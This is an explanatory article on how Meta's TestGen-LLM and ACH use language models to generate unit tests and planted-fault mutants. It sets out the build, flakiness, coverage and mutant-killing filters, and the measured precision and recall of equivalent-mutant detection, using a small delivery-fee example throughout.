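# Meta's TestGen-LLM and ACH: filtering tests written by language models

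## Unit tests, line coverage and mutation testing

TestGen-LLM and ACH are systems at Meta in which a large language model writes software tests and automatic filters decide which of them an engineer will see. TestGen-LLM extends test files that engineers have already written, and it keeps a new test only if the test runs a line of code that no existing test runs. *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues, 2024) describes its first deployment, on the Instagram and Facebook apps, between 29 October and 29 December 2023. ACH, short for Automated Compliance Hardener, takes a copy of the code and plants the kinds of small faults that Meta is concerned about, such as breaches of privacy. It keeps a test only if the test catches a planted fault that every existing test misses. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster,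 Harper and colleagues, 2025) covers its deployment from 28 October to 31 December 2024. Both systems were still in use in January 2026, when *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported that Meta had kept TestGen-LLM running for two years, with regular updates, and had built ACH into its continuous integration system, which builds and tests code changes as engineers submit them.

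Tests written by a language model need filtering because the model produces likely text, which may call a function that does not exist or state the wrong expected answer. Checking for such tests by hand would use up the time that the tool is meant to save engineers. Meta's central code repository also takes in well over 100,000 changes a week, and Alshahwan and colleagues warn that small flaws in a tool become large ones at that volume. A test is itself a program, so a machine can build it, run it and measure what it does before an engineer reads it.

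### The vocabulary, on one small function

Suppose a web shop ships orders of 50 dollars or more for free and charges 5 dollars on all others. Order totals are whole dollars. The body of the function that works out the fee has three lines:

```
fee(total):
    if total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

A *unit test* is a short program that runs one small piece of code and checks the result. A unit test for this function might call `fee(80)` and check that it returns 0. The *assertion* is the statement that makes the comparison, here `assert fee(80) == 0`. Engineers usually keep the unit tests for one class of production code in a single file, called the *test class*. The *oracle* is whatever determines whether a test should pass. Here it is the sentence in the shop's delivery terms about free shipping from 50 dollars.

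A *regression* is a fault that a later change introduces into behaviour that used to be right. For example, an engineer adds support for discount codes and, as a side effect, `fee(80)` starts to return 5. Engineers routinely use unit tests to catch regressions, and machines rerun the tests each time the code changes. A *flaky test* is unreliable for this purpose because it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on identical code. A test that requires `fee(80)` to return within a millisecond, for instance, would pass on an idle machine and fail on a busy one. Flaky tests are common. *Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (2022) cites a report that about 16% of tests at Google were flaky.

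*Line coverage* is the share of lines that the tests execute. The test on `fee(80)` executes the `if` and `return 0` but not `return 5`, so it covers two of the three lines. Adding a test on `fee(10)` brings coverage to 100%. Line coverage doesn't measure whether the tests check the results, so it would stay at 100% if both assertions were deleted. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Google in which a function creates an empty buffer, appends some stored content and returns the buffer. The tests run every line, but none checks what the buffer contains, so they would all still pass if the line that appends the content were deleted.

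Mutation testing puts small faults into code on purpose and checks whether the tests fail. A *mutant* is a copy of the code with one such fault, such as `fee` with `>` in place of `>=`. A test *kills* the mutant if it passes on the original and fails on the mutant. The test `assert fee(50) == 0` kills this one, since the mutant returns a fee of 5 dollars on an order of exactly 50. The tests on `fee(80)` and `fee(10)` do not kill it, although their assertions are sound and together they cover every line. An *equivalent mutant* behaves exactly like the original, so no test can kill it. For example, if totals are in whole dollars, `total > 49` always gives the same answer as `total >= 50`. Jia and Harman point out in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing* that no program can detect all equivalent mutants, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs always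 behave alike.

### Why a failing test is ambiguous

A language model might propose `assert fee(50) == 5`, which fails because the function returns 0. The function is right, and the assertion doesn't account for the words "or more" in the delivery terms. If the programmer had typed `>` by mistake, the function would return 5, and the test `assert fee(50) == 0` would fail because of a bug that overcharges customers. In both cases, a tool that has only the code and the test can detect only that the expected and actual values differ. It cannot determine which is correct without the delivery terms, which are not in the code.

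Software engineers call this the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an oracle as a function that accepts or rejects a sequence of inputs and observed responses, though it may give no verdict on some sequences. The paper compares the oracle with a "ground truth" that always gives the right answer. If D is the oracle, G is the ground truth and *a* is a sequence, the oracle is sound when D(*a*) ⇒ G(*a*), meaning that everything it accepts is correct, and complete when G(*a*) ⇒ D(*a*), meaning that it accepts everything that is correct.

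Outside trivial cases, testers have no ground truth for what a program should do, so they use substitutes. A full formal specification would work, but most industrial systems lack one. Crashes provide an *implicit oracle*, since a crash counts as a fault whatever the program is for, but a program can charge the wrong delivery fee without crashing. When no automatic substitute is adequate, a person has to judge the result. Language models have changed this a little. Becker and colleagues note that the title, summary and discussion attached to a code change can help a model approximate what the change's author intended. The model can still get the intention wrong, in which case the failing test is wrong too.

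TestGen-LLM discards every failing test, because Alshahwan and colleagues reason that a failing test from a model is more likely to contain an incorrect assertion than to reveal a fault. ACH also requires a test to pass on the current code, so both systems use that code as their oracle. Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025), in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, call this the regression oracle, under which any change must preserve what the previous version did. They also describe its drawback, the "Regression Only Trap", which is that tests that have to pass on the current code cannot catch a bug already in it. In the shop with the mistyped `>`, the filter discards the correct test, while `assert fee(50) == 5` passes and goes on to the next check.

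### Why mutation testing looked too expensive

Jia and Harman trace mutation testing to a 1971 student paper by Richard Lipton. In the traditional procedure, a tool applies *mutation operators*, fixed rules such as "replace *and* with *or*", throughout a program and runs the tests on each resulting mutant. The *mutation score* is the number of killed mutants divided by the number of non-equivalent ones. A surviving non-equivalent mutant points to behaviour that the tests don't check.

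The argument for using artificial faults rests on two hypotheses from 1978. The first is that competent programmers write nearly correct code, so their faults are small. The second, the coupling effect, is that tests sensitive enough to catch all the small faults will also catch most of the complicated ones. In experiments by Offutt, tests that killed the mutants with a single change also killed over 99% of those with two or three. This supports the coupling effect, but the experiments covered only a few programs and compared artificial faults only with other artificial faults.

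The obstacle to mutation testing was the computation it required, since every mutant is a separate program that must be built and tested. *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (Beller, Wong and colleagues, 2020) examined this problem at Facebook, as Meta was then called. There are more than 100 known principled ways to mutate source code, and even very small programs have too many possible mutants to generate, let alone test. Most research had therefore stayed academic or been limited to small projects. Industrial codebases can be far larger. Petrović and colleagues reported that Google had about two billion lines of code and more than 500 million test runs a day, not counting any tests on mutants.

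The work that mutation testing required of developers was at least as serious a problem. Beller and colleagues thought it unclear how a developer should raise a mutation score, and whether a higher score had practical benefits. A surviving mutant may be equivalent to the original program, or it may not be worth killing. Petrović and colleagues give the example of a mutant that changes a list's initial capacity from 64 to 16. An engineer could write a test that detects the change, but the test would depend on an implementation detail and raise false alarms later. Developers at Google at first classified 85% of the mutants they received as unproductive, and dealing with a single mutant takes several minutes.

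Beller's team tried to reduce both burdens with Mutation Monkey, a tool that based its faults on patterns in real mistakes rather than on general rules. The researchers drew these patterns from a public collection of bugs in open-source Java projects, more than 18,000 fixes for crashes in Facebook's mobile code, and small edits that had flipped a test between passing and failing. The tool planted faults only in lines that engineers had just changed, and ran the tests at off-peak hours. In two months it made over 15,000 mutants, and roughly 60–70% of them survived Facebook's tests. The researchers cite a survival rate of 15% for generic mutants at Google. A high survival rate means that less computing time is wasted on faults the tests would have caught anyway, but Beller and colleagues caution that the rate also depends on how thorough the tests are.

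The researchers then showed 26 developers surviving mutants of code they had recently changed. 22 developers agreed that their mutant exposed a lack of testing, but only about half that number planned to write a test for it. One developer said the code was about to be retired, another said the altered value was only logged, and a third asked why the tool did not add the missing test itself.

By 2021, mutation testing no longer took excessive resources unless it mutated everything. Google had collected six years of developer feedback on a version that mutates only changed lines that tests already cover and skips uninteresting code such as log statements. The feedback helped raise the share of productive mutants from 15% to 89%. In announcing ACH, Meta (2025) complained that people still had to write by hand each test meant to kill a mutant, with no guarantee that it would work, and that mutants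 generated by rules bore little relation to the faults anyone was worried about. ACH uses a language model both to make the mutants and to write the tests.

### Two questions for code from a model

TestGen-LLM and ACH both follow an approach that Meta calls Assured LLM-Based Software Engineering, which Alshahwan, Harman and colleagues (2024) describe in *Assured LLM-Based Software Engineering*. Any code that a model generates must preserve the properties of the original and improve on it in a way that can be verified and measured. Filters discard code that fails either requirement, unless a repair or a new prompt fixes the problem, and a person is involved only as the final reviewer. The approach comes from genetic improvement, which generates many variants of a program and keeps those that do better on some measure, such as running time. It mostly suits background work, because rebuilding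 an app and running its tests takes far longer than the second or so that a programmer will wait for an editor to complete a line.

When a language model changes ordinary product code, it is hard to check that the change breaks nothing and that it improves the code. A model that rewrites a function to make it faster can easily break it, and speed is hard to measure reliably. Harman and colleagues argue that both checks are much easier for tests. Adding a test without removing any cannot lower coverage or lose the ability to catch a fault, provided that the tests run independently of one another. Improvement can be checked automatically. TestGen-LLM checks whether a new test covers additional lines, and ACH checks whether it catches a planted fault that no earlier test caught.

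The argument is sound for the properties it names. But a test suite also takes time to run and effort to maintain, and a test that checks incidental behavior of the current code will fail when someone changes that code for a good reason. Neither measure accounts for these problems, so the engineer who reads the test has to judge them.

The test reaches that engineer as a *diff*, Meta's word for a code change submitted for review. In *code review*, the author's colleagues read the diff, comment on it, and either accept it into the code base or send it back. Meta (2022) said that every diff had to be reviewed. The company has since relaxed this rule. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reviews and merges some low-risk diffs with no human reviewer. The system excludes AI editing jobs with "test" in their names so that people keep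 oversight of the test infrastructure. Engineers judged most of the early output of TestGen-LLM and ACH at *test-a-thons*, periods of a few days in which Meta engineers concentrate on writing or reviewing tests.

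## How TestGen-LLM generates and filters tests

At Instagram and Facebook, TestGen-LLM extended test classes written in Kotlin, a programming language for Android apps. The web shop's delivery-fee function is enough to show how one test gets from the prompt to code review. Suppose the shop's test class contains only the test on `fee(80)`, which never runs `return 5`.

### Asking for a test

The tool fills in a prompt template with the existing test class and, in most templates, the *class under test*, the production code that the tests check. Alshahwan and colleagues used four templates. Several mention corner cases, which are unusual inputs or conditions such as an empty list or, in the shop, an order of exactly 50 dollars.

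| Prompt | Code in the prompt | Request |
|---|---|---|
| `extend_test` | Test class only | Write an extended test class that covers some extra corner cases |
| `extend_coverage` | Test class and class under test | Write an extended test class that increases coverage |
| `corner_cases` | Test class and class under test | Write an extended test class that covers corner cases the original missed and increases coverage |
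| `statement_to_complete` | Test class and class under test | No instruction: the text announces an extended test class and stops where that class would begin |

With `extend_test`, the model sees the existing tests but not the code they test. Including the class under test gives better results, but a test class is usually much smaller than the code it tests, so `extend_test` still works for a model with a small context window. `statement_to_complete` uses an unfinished statement instead of an instruction because language models are built to continue text and so might do better with it.

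All four prompts include the existing tests, and the model tends to copy their style. Generated tests at Meta followed the naming, comments and structure of the class they extended. They also used the assertion helper functions that some teams had written. This would be hard to achieve with hand-written rules. However, the model also copies outdated habits if they are still common in the code it was trained on.

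In the shop example, the model might return a class containing the old test on `fee(80)` and a new test, `assert fee(10) == 5`. TestGen-LLM extracts the individual test cases from the response and filters them.

### From the build to code review

The first filter tries to build the candidate with the app's existing build system. The test on `fee(10)` builds. If it had called a function the shop doesn't have, such as `delivery_fee(10)`, the build would fail and the tool would discard the test immediately.

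Next, the tool runs the test and discards it if it fails. `fee(10)` returns 5, so the candidate passes. If it then fails any of five runs, the tool treats it as flaky. Repeating a unit test takes little compute because each run exercises little code. Five passes make flakiness less likely but do not rule it out.

A reliable test may still repeat what an existing test does. The last filter therefore measures which lines the candidate runs, and keeps it only if at least one of those lines is not run by any existing test class in the same *build target*. A build target is a group of files that the build system builds together, and at Meta it usually corresponds to a directory. If another test file in the shop's directory already ran `return 5`, the tool would discard the new test. No other test there runs that line, so the new test raises coverage from two lines to three and the tool keeps it.

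TestGen-LLM then adds the test to the original test class and submits the result as a diff that documents the gain in coverage. In an early trial, the diffs listed only the files where coverage had risen. Some reviewers asked for more information, so the team added full coverage details for each file. For the test-a-thon in November 2023, team members wrote the diff summaries by hand, using numbers from the tool, and marked any interpretation as a human note. By December, the tool was writing the summaries itself. Each diff contains one test, so an engineer can accept or reject each test separately.

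The documented gain in coverage is usually small. The tool produced 17 tests at the November test-a-thon, with a median gain of 2.5 lines, and six of them covered only one new line. The newly covered lines were typically early returns or code for special values such as an empty list. One test, however, reached a method that no test had covered before and added coverage for 1,326 lines, including code in 28 files that previously had none.

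A large gain in coverage can indicate a problem with the test. Unit tests normally replace the components that a piece of code relies on with simple stand-ins, called mocks. Alshahwan and colleagues warn that if most of the new coverage lies outside the class under test, the test may lack adequate mocks and be checking how several components work together. They planned to flag such cases to reviewers.

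During the November test-a-thon, the team ran TestGen-LLM on a directory whenever an engineer submitted new tests there. This timing matters because Meta had found with earlier testing tools that engineers judge a suggestion faster and more accurately while they still have the relevant code in mind.

The filters either accept a candidate test or discard it. *Assured LLM-Based Software Engineering* (Alshahwan et al.), which sets out Meta's general design, also allows a system to score how badly a candidate fails and use the score to improve the next prompt. The 2023 version of TestGen-LLM did not do this, so it discarded a candidate with one misspelled function name even if a trivial repair would have made it a good test.

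### Why existing tests stay in place

The prompts ask for an extended version of the whole test class, and a model that writes out a whole class can drop or alter an existing test. TestGen-LLM avoids this by adding the new test to the original class and keeping every existing test. Alshahwan and colleagues call this non-regression "by construction", because it follows from how the tool assembles the class and needs no further check.

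In symbols, let *T* be the existing tests and *C*(*T*) the set of lines they run. Adding a test *t* gives

*C*(*T* ∪ {*t*}) = *C*(*T*) ∪ *C*({*t*}),

which contains everything in *C*(*T*), so coverage cannot fall.

The guarantee depends on the tests running independently. Suppose a new test changes the shop's threshold for free delivery to 100 dollars and doesn't change it back. If the unchanged old test on `fee(80)` runs afterwards, it gets 5 instead of 0 and fails, although nobody has touched the production code.

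### One guarantee per test

The first version of TestGen-LLM guaranteed improvement for the test class as a whole. The team tried it on eight diffs and sent them through normal code review. One diff contained four tests that differed only superficially, but it met the guarantee because the class as a whole had better coverage than before.

The same thing could happen in the shop if the model proposed tests on `fee(10)`, `fee(20)`, `fee(30)` and `fee(40)`. All four run `return 5`, so any one of them would provide the entire coverage gain. The team changed the tool so that each test must add coverage of its own. The comparison must include generated tests that the tool has already kept, because otherwise each of the four would appear to add `return 5`. In deployment, Alshahwan and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if the test added coverage over all existing tests, including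 earlier generated ones. The tool would therefore keep the test on `fee(10)` and discard the other three.

Measuring tests one by one takes more computing time than measuring a class once. It also doesn't show which of two tests is better when both cover the same code. In the shop example, if the model proposes `fee(10)` and `fee(49)`, the coverage filter keeps whichever it processes first. But `fee(49)` is the better test because it would fail if an engineer later lowered the threshold to 40 dollars by mistake, while `fee(10)` would still pass.

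Later versions also filter out repeated tests. Both of Meta's models often responded to the same prompt with almost identical tests that differed only in name. The team noticed that two generated tests tended to be either near-verbatim copies or very different, which made the filter simple to build. It compares the bodies of the tests, ignoring their names, and removes any candidate whose body matches an earlier one.

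A text comparison can identify a copy without building or running it. It would not match the tests on `fee(10)` and `fee(20)`, because their text differs, so the coverage filter is still needed to remove such duplicates. Alshahwan and colleagues suggest that tools for detecting similar code could help find these near-copies.

### Combining models, prompts and temperatures

Each test must pass the filters on its own, so TestGen-LLM can combine tests from several sources in the same class. Alshahwan and colleagues call this an ensemble approach. They used two language models built for general use inside Meta, which they name only LLM1 and LLM2 because the details are commercially sensitive.

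Before the wider rollout in December 2023, the team compared models and prompts on 86 Instagram components, 31 from Stories and 55 from Reels. LLM1 produced 13 tests that passed every filter, and LLM2 produced 16. The table gives the number of tests that only one of the four prompts found.

| Prompt | Unique tests with LLM1 | Unique tests with LLM2 |
|---|---|---|
| `extend_coverage` | 2 | 5 |
| `corner_cases` | 1 | 1 |
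| `extend_test` | 1 | 2 |
| `statement_to_complete` | 0 | 2 |

`extend_coverage` did best with both models. `extend_test` found tests that the other prompts missed, although it gave the models the least information. The team found no sign that writing the prompt as an unfinished statement helped, though they had thought it might.

Combining the models seems to have helped too. LLM1 alone improved 15% of the test classes, LLM2 alone improved 19%, and the two together improved about 25%, which is only about five more classes than LLM2 alone. The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from using different models and prompts, because running LLM2 with its best prompt several more times might also have found extra tests.

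The other setting was *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At zero the model almost always picks the most likely next word, and higher values give more varied answers. In the experiment, zero did slightly better than the next-best settings, 0.2 and 0.5, with about 4% of the suggested tests passing every filter at each of the three. The team chose LLM2, `extend_coverage` and a temperature of zero as the defaults. Engineers could pick another model or prompt, combine both models, or have the tool try every temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

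In practice, the tool mostly ran on its default settings. During the test-a-thons, it made more than 30,000 attempts at temperature zero and fewer than 1,600 at any other setting. LLM2 accounted for 28,654 attempts and LLM1 for 3,173. The deployment results therefore mostly describe one model at one temperature, and are weak evidence about the ensemble. An ensemble benefits from variety, which a temperature of zero reduces. Alshahwan and colleagues suspect that the default temperature contributed to the repeated tests.

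### Why the filter counts lines

Line coverage misses some untested behaviour that a finer measure would detect. *Branch coverage* is the share of possible outcomes of the decisions in the code that the tests exercise. Suppose the shop's programmer had written the function on one line:

```
return 0 if total >= 50 else 5
```

The test on `fee(80)` now covers the only line, so TestGen-LLM would discard the test on `fee(10)` because it adds no line coverage. The 5-dollar charge would then go untested. A filter based on branch coverage would keep the test, because the charge is a new branch outcome.

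Alshahwan and colleagues report that Meta used line coverage because branch coverage was not available at the scale of testing it required, although JaCoCo, a coverage tool for Java and Kotlin code, can in theory record branches. They call line coverage an "expedient proxy" for improvement. They thought the best criterion would probably be whether a test kills mutants, because research had found that this reveals faults better than other kinds of coverage. But they considered it too computationally demanding to deploy at Meta's scale, and cited the earlier Facebook study by Beller and colleagues.

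The coverage filter can keep a test that runs new lines but checks nothing, since none of the filters requires an assertion, and it can discard a test that checks something important but runs no new lines. For example, once the shop has tests on `fee(80)` and `fee(10)`, the filter would discard `assert fee(50) == 0`, the only one of the three tests that kills the mutant with `>` in place of `>=`.

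ACH later gave Meta a way to estimate how often a coverage filter might reject useful tests. Foster and colleagues report that ACH generated 571 tests, each of which caught a planted fault that the existing tests missed. Of these, 277 added no line coverage, so a filter like TestGen-LLM's would have rejected almost half of them.

### Use since 2023

Meta built the part of ACH that writes tests by slightly modifying TestGen-LLM. ACH prompts the language model to write tests that catch a planted fault instead of tests that reach uncovered lines. It still measures any coverage a test adds and reports it to the reviewer, but Harman and colleagues deliberately treat added coverage as a side benefit rather than a target.

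According to Becker and colleagues, TestGen-LLM was still based on line coverage in January 2026, after two years of updates. For their experiments in November 2025, they ran the original version with and without the requirement that tests add coverage, to see how often tests written for the code before a change would fail after it.

Meta's work has shifted towards tests meant to fail, to expose a bug in a new change before it enters the code base. By October 2026, *Catching Bugs Before They Land* (Thummala, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) had described this approach at full scale.

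## How ACH makes mutants and the tests that kill them

ACH adds a stage before TestGen-LLM's test generator. A language model first writes a faulty version of the class under test, and ACH checks that the existing tests all pass on it. If they do, ACH prompts the model for a test that must catch that fault. In the deployment that Foster and colleagues describe, one model, Llama 3.1 70B (released by Meta in 2024), did all the writing and judging, while ordinary programs with fixed rules did the building, running and comparing.

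| Step | What happens | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Concern | Engineers supply text about a kind of fault, such as an earlier bug | People |
| 2. Fault | A prompt asks for a version of the class with faults of that kind | Llama 3.1 70B |
| 3. Survival | The mutant must build and pass all existing tests | Rules |
| 4. Text comparison | ACH discards a mutant whose code is identical to the original | Rules |
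| 5. Equivalence | A prompt asks whether the two versions always do the same thing | Llama 3.1 70B |
| 6. Test | A prompt asks for tests that pass on the original and fail on the mutant | Llama 3.1 70B |
| 7. Verification | The test must build, pass reliably on the original and fail on the mutant | Rules |
| 8. Review | An engineer accepts or rejects the test | People |

### From a concern to a faulty class

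The text can describe earlier faults, user requirements, technical limits of the system, engineers' or managers' concerns, or regulators' demands. For the 2024 deployment, the team used privacy faults that engineers had found during development. Meta wrote in February 2025 that the description can be incomplete or even contradict itself. ACH can accept such text because it is only used in a prompt, and no later automatic step compares the mutant with the description.

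That prompt contains background on the concern, the class under test, its existing test class and a diff with an example of the fault. It asks the model to rewrite the class so that each method contains a typical bug that violates privacy in a similar way, and to put a comment before and after each altered passage.

Suppose the web shop once had a bug that refused a discount to customers who had spent exactly the minimum. An engineer gives ACH the diff that caused it, and the model makes the same mistake in the delivery fee:

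```
fee(total):
    # mutant starts
    if total > 50:
    # mutant ends
        return 0
    return 5
```

The shop's tests on `fee(80)` and `fee(10)` both pass on this version, so the mutant survives. If either had failed, ACH would have discarded the mutant, because the shop's tests would already catch the fault.

Because the prompt asks for a bug in every method, one mutated class can contain several bugs. The class survives only if the existing tests miss all of them, and a new test can then kill it by catching any one.

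ACH keeps mutants out of production and discards them after generating tests from them. Discarding them also avoids the need to maintain stored mutants, which can stop making sense when engineers change the surrounding code.

### Few mutants, aimed at one concern

A rule-based tool might instead replace `>=` in `fee` with `>`, `<` and `==`, change 50 to 51 and 5 to 0, and then do the same throughout the shop's code. It has no information about which of these changes would overcharge a customer. According to Meta's *LLMs are the key to mutation testing and better compliance* (2025), ACH can run at scale because it makes fewer mutants, each aimed at a specific kind of fault, such as a message reaching the wrong audience.

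ACH stops making mutants for a class once it has one that builds and passes the existing tests. Foster and colleagues chose this rule because they first wanted to find out which tests were relevant to privacy. They could then return to the code that the relevant tests covered, hoping that neighbouring code would be relevant too.

The drawback of this rule is that an exact copy of the original class also builds and passes every existing test, and the model often returned one. The 9,095 mutants that reached this point eventually led to 571 tests, but 2,246 of the mutants (25%) were identical to the original. Since the search stops at the first survivor, each copy ended the search for its class without producing a test. A copy may be a reasonable response for some classes, because their code has nothing to do with privacy. For the others, ACH could have kept searching until a mutant also passed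 the text comparison.

Foster and colleagues compare the 25% with rule-based tools, where equivalent mutants of all kinds typically make up 10% to 15% of the output. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the 25% is a share of only the mutants that survived the existing tests. Equivalent mutants always survive, so removing the mutants that the tests kill raises the proportion that are equivalent.

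### Writing a test and checking the kill

Mutants that pass the equivalence check go to the modified version of TestGen-LLM. Its prompt contains the original class, the mutated class and the existing test class. The prompt describes the original as correct and asks for an extended test class whose extra tests pass on the original and fail on the mutant. The comments around each fault show the model where the two versions differ.

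For the shop, the model might propose `assert fee(50) == 0`. ACH builds the test and runs it on both versions. The test kills the mutant, so ACH keeps the test, although it adds no line coverage. If the model had proposed `assert fee(60) == 0`, the test would have passed on both versions and ACH would have discarded it.

ACH submits the test as a diff whose summary explains the kind of fault and gives the killed mutant as an example. Harman and colleagues point out that this makes the reviewer's job easier. A reviewer of a TestGen-LLM test has to decide whether the test is right to pass on the current code and whether it is likely to catch a future regression. With ACH, the reviewer only has to decide whether the test is right to pass, because the mutant is already an example of a fault the test catches.

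### Three guarantees and two aspirations

Foster and colleagues list three properties that ACH guarantees for every test it proposes:

- **It builds.** The test has no syntax errors or missing dependencies.
- **It passes reliably.** The test passes consistently on the current code, so it is not flaky.
- **It catches something new.** The test fails on at least one fault that no existing test catches.

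ACH can verify each of these by building or running code, with a yes-or-no result. Harman and colleagues count the coverage report as another verifiable assurance. The team added it after reviewers in an early trial with 30 tests worked out the gains by hand.

ACH also aims for many of the tests to be relevant to the concern and for most to match the style of the existing tests, but it cannot guarantee either. Both properties depend on what the model writes and are partly a matter of opinion, so Foster and colleagues leave them to code review.

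Engineers judged only 36% of the tests they scored to be relevant to privacy. Foster and colleagues noticed that some mutants belonged to the right general class of fault but did not reproduce the specific fault in the example, and they had no reliable way to measure how similar two faults are. Meta therefore overstated the guarantee when it wrote in a February 2025 post that ACH proves its tests will catch bugs of the kind described. ACH proves that a test catches one planted fault, and a person still has to judge whether that fault is the kind the engineer was worried about.

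### How well the model recognises equivalent mutants

For the equivalence check, ACH gives the model both versions of the class. It prompts the model to answer "yes" if they will always do exactly the same thing, and otherwise "no" with an explanation of how their behaviour can differ. In deployment, the model gave no answer for 13% of the mutants that had survived the existing tests. ACH dropped these along with the ones the model labelled equivalent.

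To find out how often the answers were right, Foster and colleagues judged a random sample of mutants by hand. They aimed for 100 from each of the four platforms with the most mutants: Messenger, WhatsApp, Instagram and Meta's wearable devices. After they excluded mutants whose original code had since changed, 381 remained. Of these, 137 (36%) were equivalent.

The researchers counted a mutant as non-equivalent if it changed any value inside the code, even if later code always hid the change. For example, a mutant of `fee` that sets the fee to 7 dollars and then overwrites it with the right amount would count as non-equivalent, even though a test that checks only the returned fee could never kill it. The researchers accepted this because tracing every change to the output by hand takes a lot of work.

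Most of the judgements were easy, and only 10 of the 381 mutants took noticeably longer to decide. In 93 cases, the model had added a comment without changing any code. One of these comments described a nonexistent bug in which the code no longer checked whether a user was inactivated. Comments like this can mislead the detector because it is a language model and processes comments and code together as text.

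Foster and colleagues measured the detector in two ways. *Precision* is the share of mutants labelled equivalent that really are equivalent. *Recall* is the share of equivalent mutants that the detector labels as such. If a missing answer counts as "equivalent", the detector correctly labelled 65 mutants equivalent, wrongly labelled another 17 equivalent, and missed 72 that were equivalent. This gives

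precision = 65 / (65 + 17) = 0.79

recall = 65 / (65 + 72) = 0.47.

So the detector was usually right when it labelled a mutant equivalent, but it found fewer than half of the equivalent mutants. The table shows how the results change with other ways of counting and with two simple rules.

| Method | Correctly labelled equivalent | Wrongly labelled equivalent | Equivalent but missed | Precision | Recall |
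|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, leaving out missing answers | 56 | 2 | 72 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| Model alone, counting missing answers as "equivalent" | 65 | 17 | 72 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Plus a rule that finds identical code | 161 | 17 | 72 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Plus a rule that first removes added comments | 183 | 9 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

A text comparison finds identical copies without the model, and including 96 of them raised recall to 0.69. Removing the added comments turns comment-only mutants into identical copies too, which cut missed mutants from 72 to 8. After seeing this result, the team built comment removal into ACH.

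The counts in the last row are slightly inconsistent with the others. Removing comments cannot change how many mutants are truly equivalent, yet the total falls from 233 (161 + 72) to 191 (183 + 8). This makes little difference to the conclusion, because if all 64 mutants that the detector no longer missed had counted as correctly labelled, precision would still be at least 0.93 and recall would be 0.97.

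High precision matters more than high recall in ACH's detector of equivalent mutants, because ACH loses any test it could have generated from a real fault that the detector wrongly labels equivalent. Missing an equivalent mutant only wastes computing time on a mutant that no test can kill.

Engineers never see the effort wasted on equivalent mutants. They review tests, and the only mutants they might look at are examples of what a test catches. A reliable test gives the same result on an equivalent mutant as on the original code, so ACH discards tests written for equivalent mutants.

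### Why the kind of mutant matters

A precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.96 are surprisingly high for a problem that no program can solve in general. Foster and colleagues attribute these results to the mutants rather than to the model's skill at comparing programs. The mutants were easy to sort because they tended to change the code's behaviour either obviously or not at all, as when a mutant only added comments. The researchers caution that this pattern might be specific to Kotlin, Android, Meta or privacy faults, although nothing in their method suggests that it is.

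Language models are much worse at detecting equivalent mutants when the mutants are made by rules. In *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested several models on MutantBench, a public collection of mutants already labeled as equivalent or not. They removed all comments from the code and used a yes-or-no prompt much like ACH's. Their test set had 1,650 Java mutants, of which 249 were equivalent.

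They scored the models by macro F1, the average of the F1 for equivalent mutants and the F1 for non-equivalent ones. F1 combines precision and recall. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 54% and Llama 3 8B scored 49%. The best of the six models, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, scored 61%. These are poor results, since a program that labelled every mutant non-equivalent would score 46%. By the same measure, the counts for ACH's detector give about 71% for the model alone and 96% with both rules.

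This comparison supports the explanation that ACH's mutants are easier, but it doesn't prove it, because the models differ too. Llama 3 8B is much smaller than the model in ACH, and the GPT-4 version dates from 2023. The 96% also includes identical copies, which need no judgement.

Training a model for the task helped much more than prompting. UniXCoder, a small model for code, scored 87% after Shu and colleagues trained it on other mutants from MutantBench. A trained detector might therefore help if ACH began to produce subtler mutants. However, the training and test mutants came from the same 19 Java programs, so the score could be lower on unfamiliar code.

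### Changes since the first deployment

Foster and colleagues described their results as a baseline. They had used short prompts and one model, with no *fine-tuning* (further training on examples of a particular task). They also suggested raising coverage by generating many kinds of mutant for one method and prompting the model for a test to kill each one.

In September 2025, Meta said it was looking into fine-tuning and better prompts to make the mutants more relevant. It was also working to extend ACH to concerns besides privacy and languages besides Kotlin. InfoQ's *Meta Applies Mutation Testing with LLM to Improve Compliance Coverage* (2026) still described that expansion as ongoing in January 2026.

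The largest change has been in how Meta uses ACH's test writer. In continuous integration, ACH discards any generated test that fails on a newly submitted diff, because a failing test can't be added to the code base with the diff. But such a test may have found a bug in the diff. Meta tried to find these tests by checking which discarded tests passed on the code before the change. Becker and colleagues report that so few did that the team gave up in November 2025.

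In September 2025, Meta began running two other workflows in production that deliberately look for bugs in new diffs. The simpler one treats the diff itself as the mutant, so ACH's test writer tries to produce a test that passes on the old code and fails on the new code. Most changes are not bugs, so this workflow relies on later checks to remove false alarms.

The other workflow prompts a language model to work out the purpose of the diff and list mistakes an engineer could make in implementing it. It creates mutants of the old code that contain those mistakes, generates tests that kill them, and runs the tests on the new code. Suppose an engineer at the shop submits a diff that adds discount codes. The model might list the mistake of subtracting the discount before checking for free delivery. A test that kills a mutant with this mistake would also fail on the diff if the engineer had made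 the same mistake.

Tests from these workflows do not need to stay in the code base. In February 2026, Meta presented this as an advantage because engineers have no tests to maintain and get involved only when a test appears to have caught a bug. However, a discarded test gives no protection against later changes.

Becker and colleagues therefore propose keeping the tests that pass on the new code, as ACH does. Between 11 November and 11 December 2025, 7,987 of the 8,797 tests from the two workflows passed. But 5,436 of the passing tests came from the workflow that treats the diff as the mutant. A test that passes on the diff did not kill that mutant, so it is not guaranteed, as ACH's tests are, to catch a fault that the existing tests miss.

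## What passing each filter proves and what it leaves open

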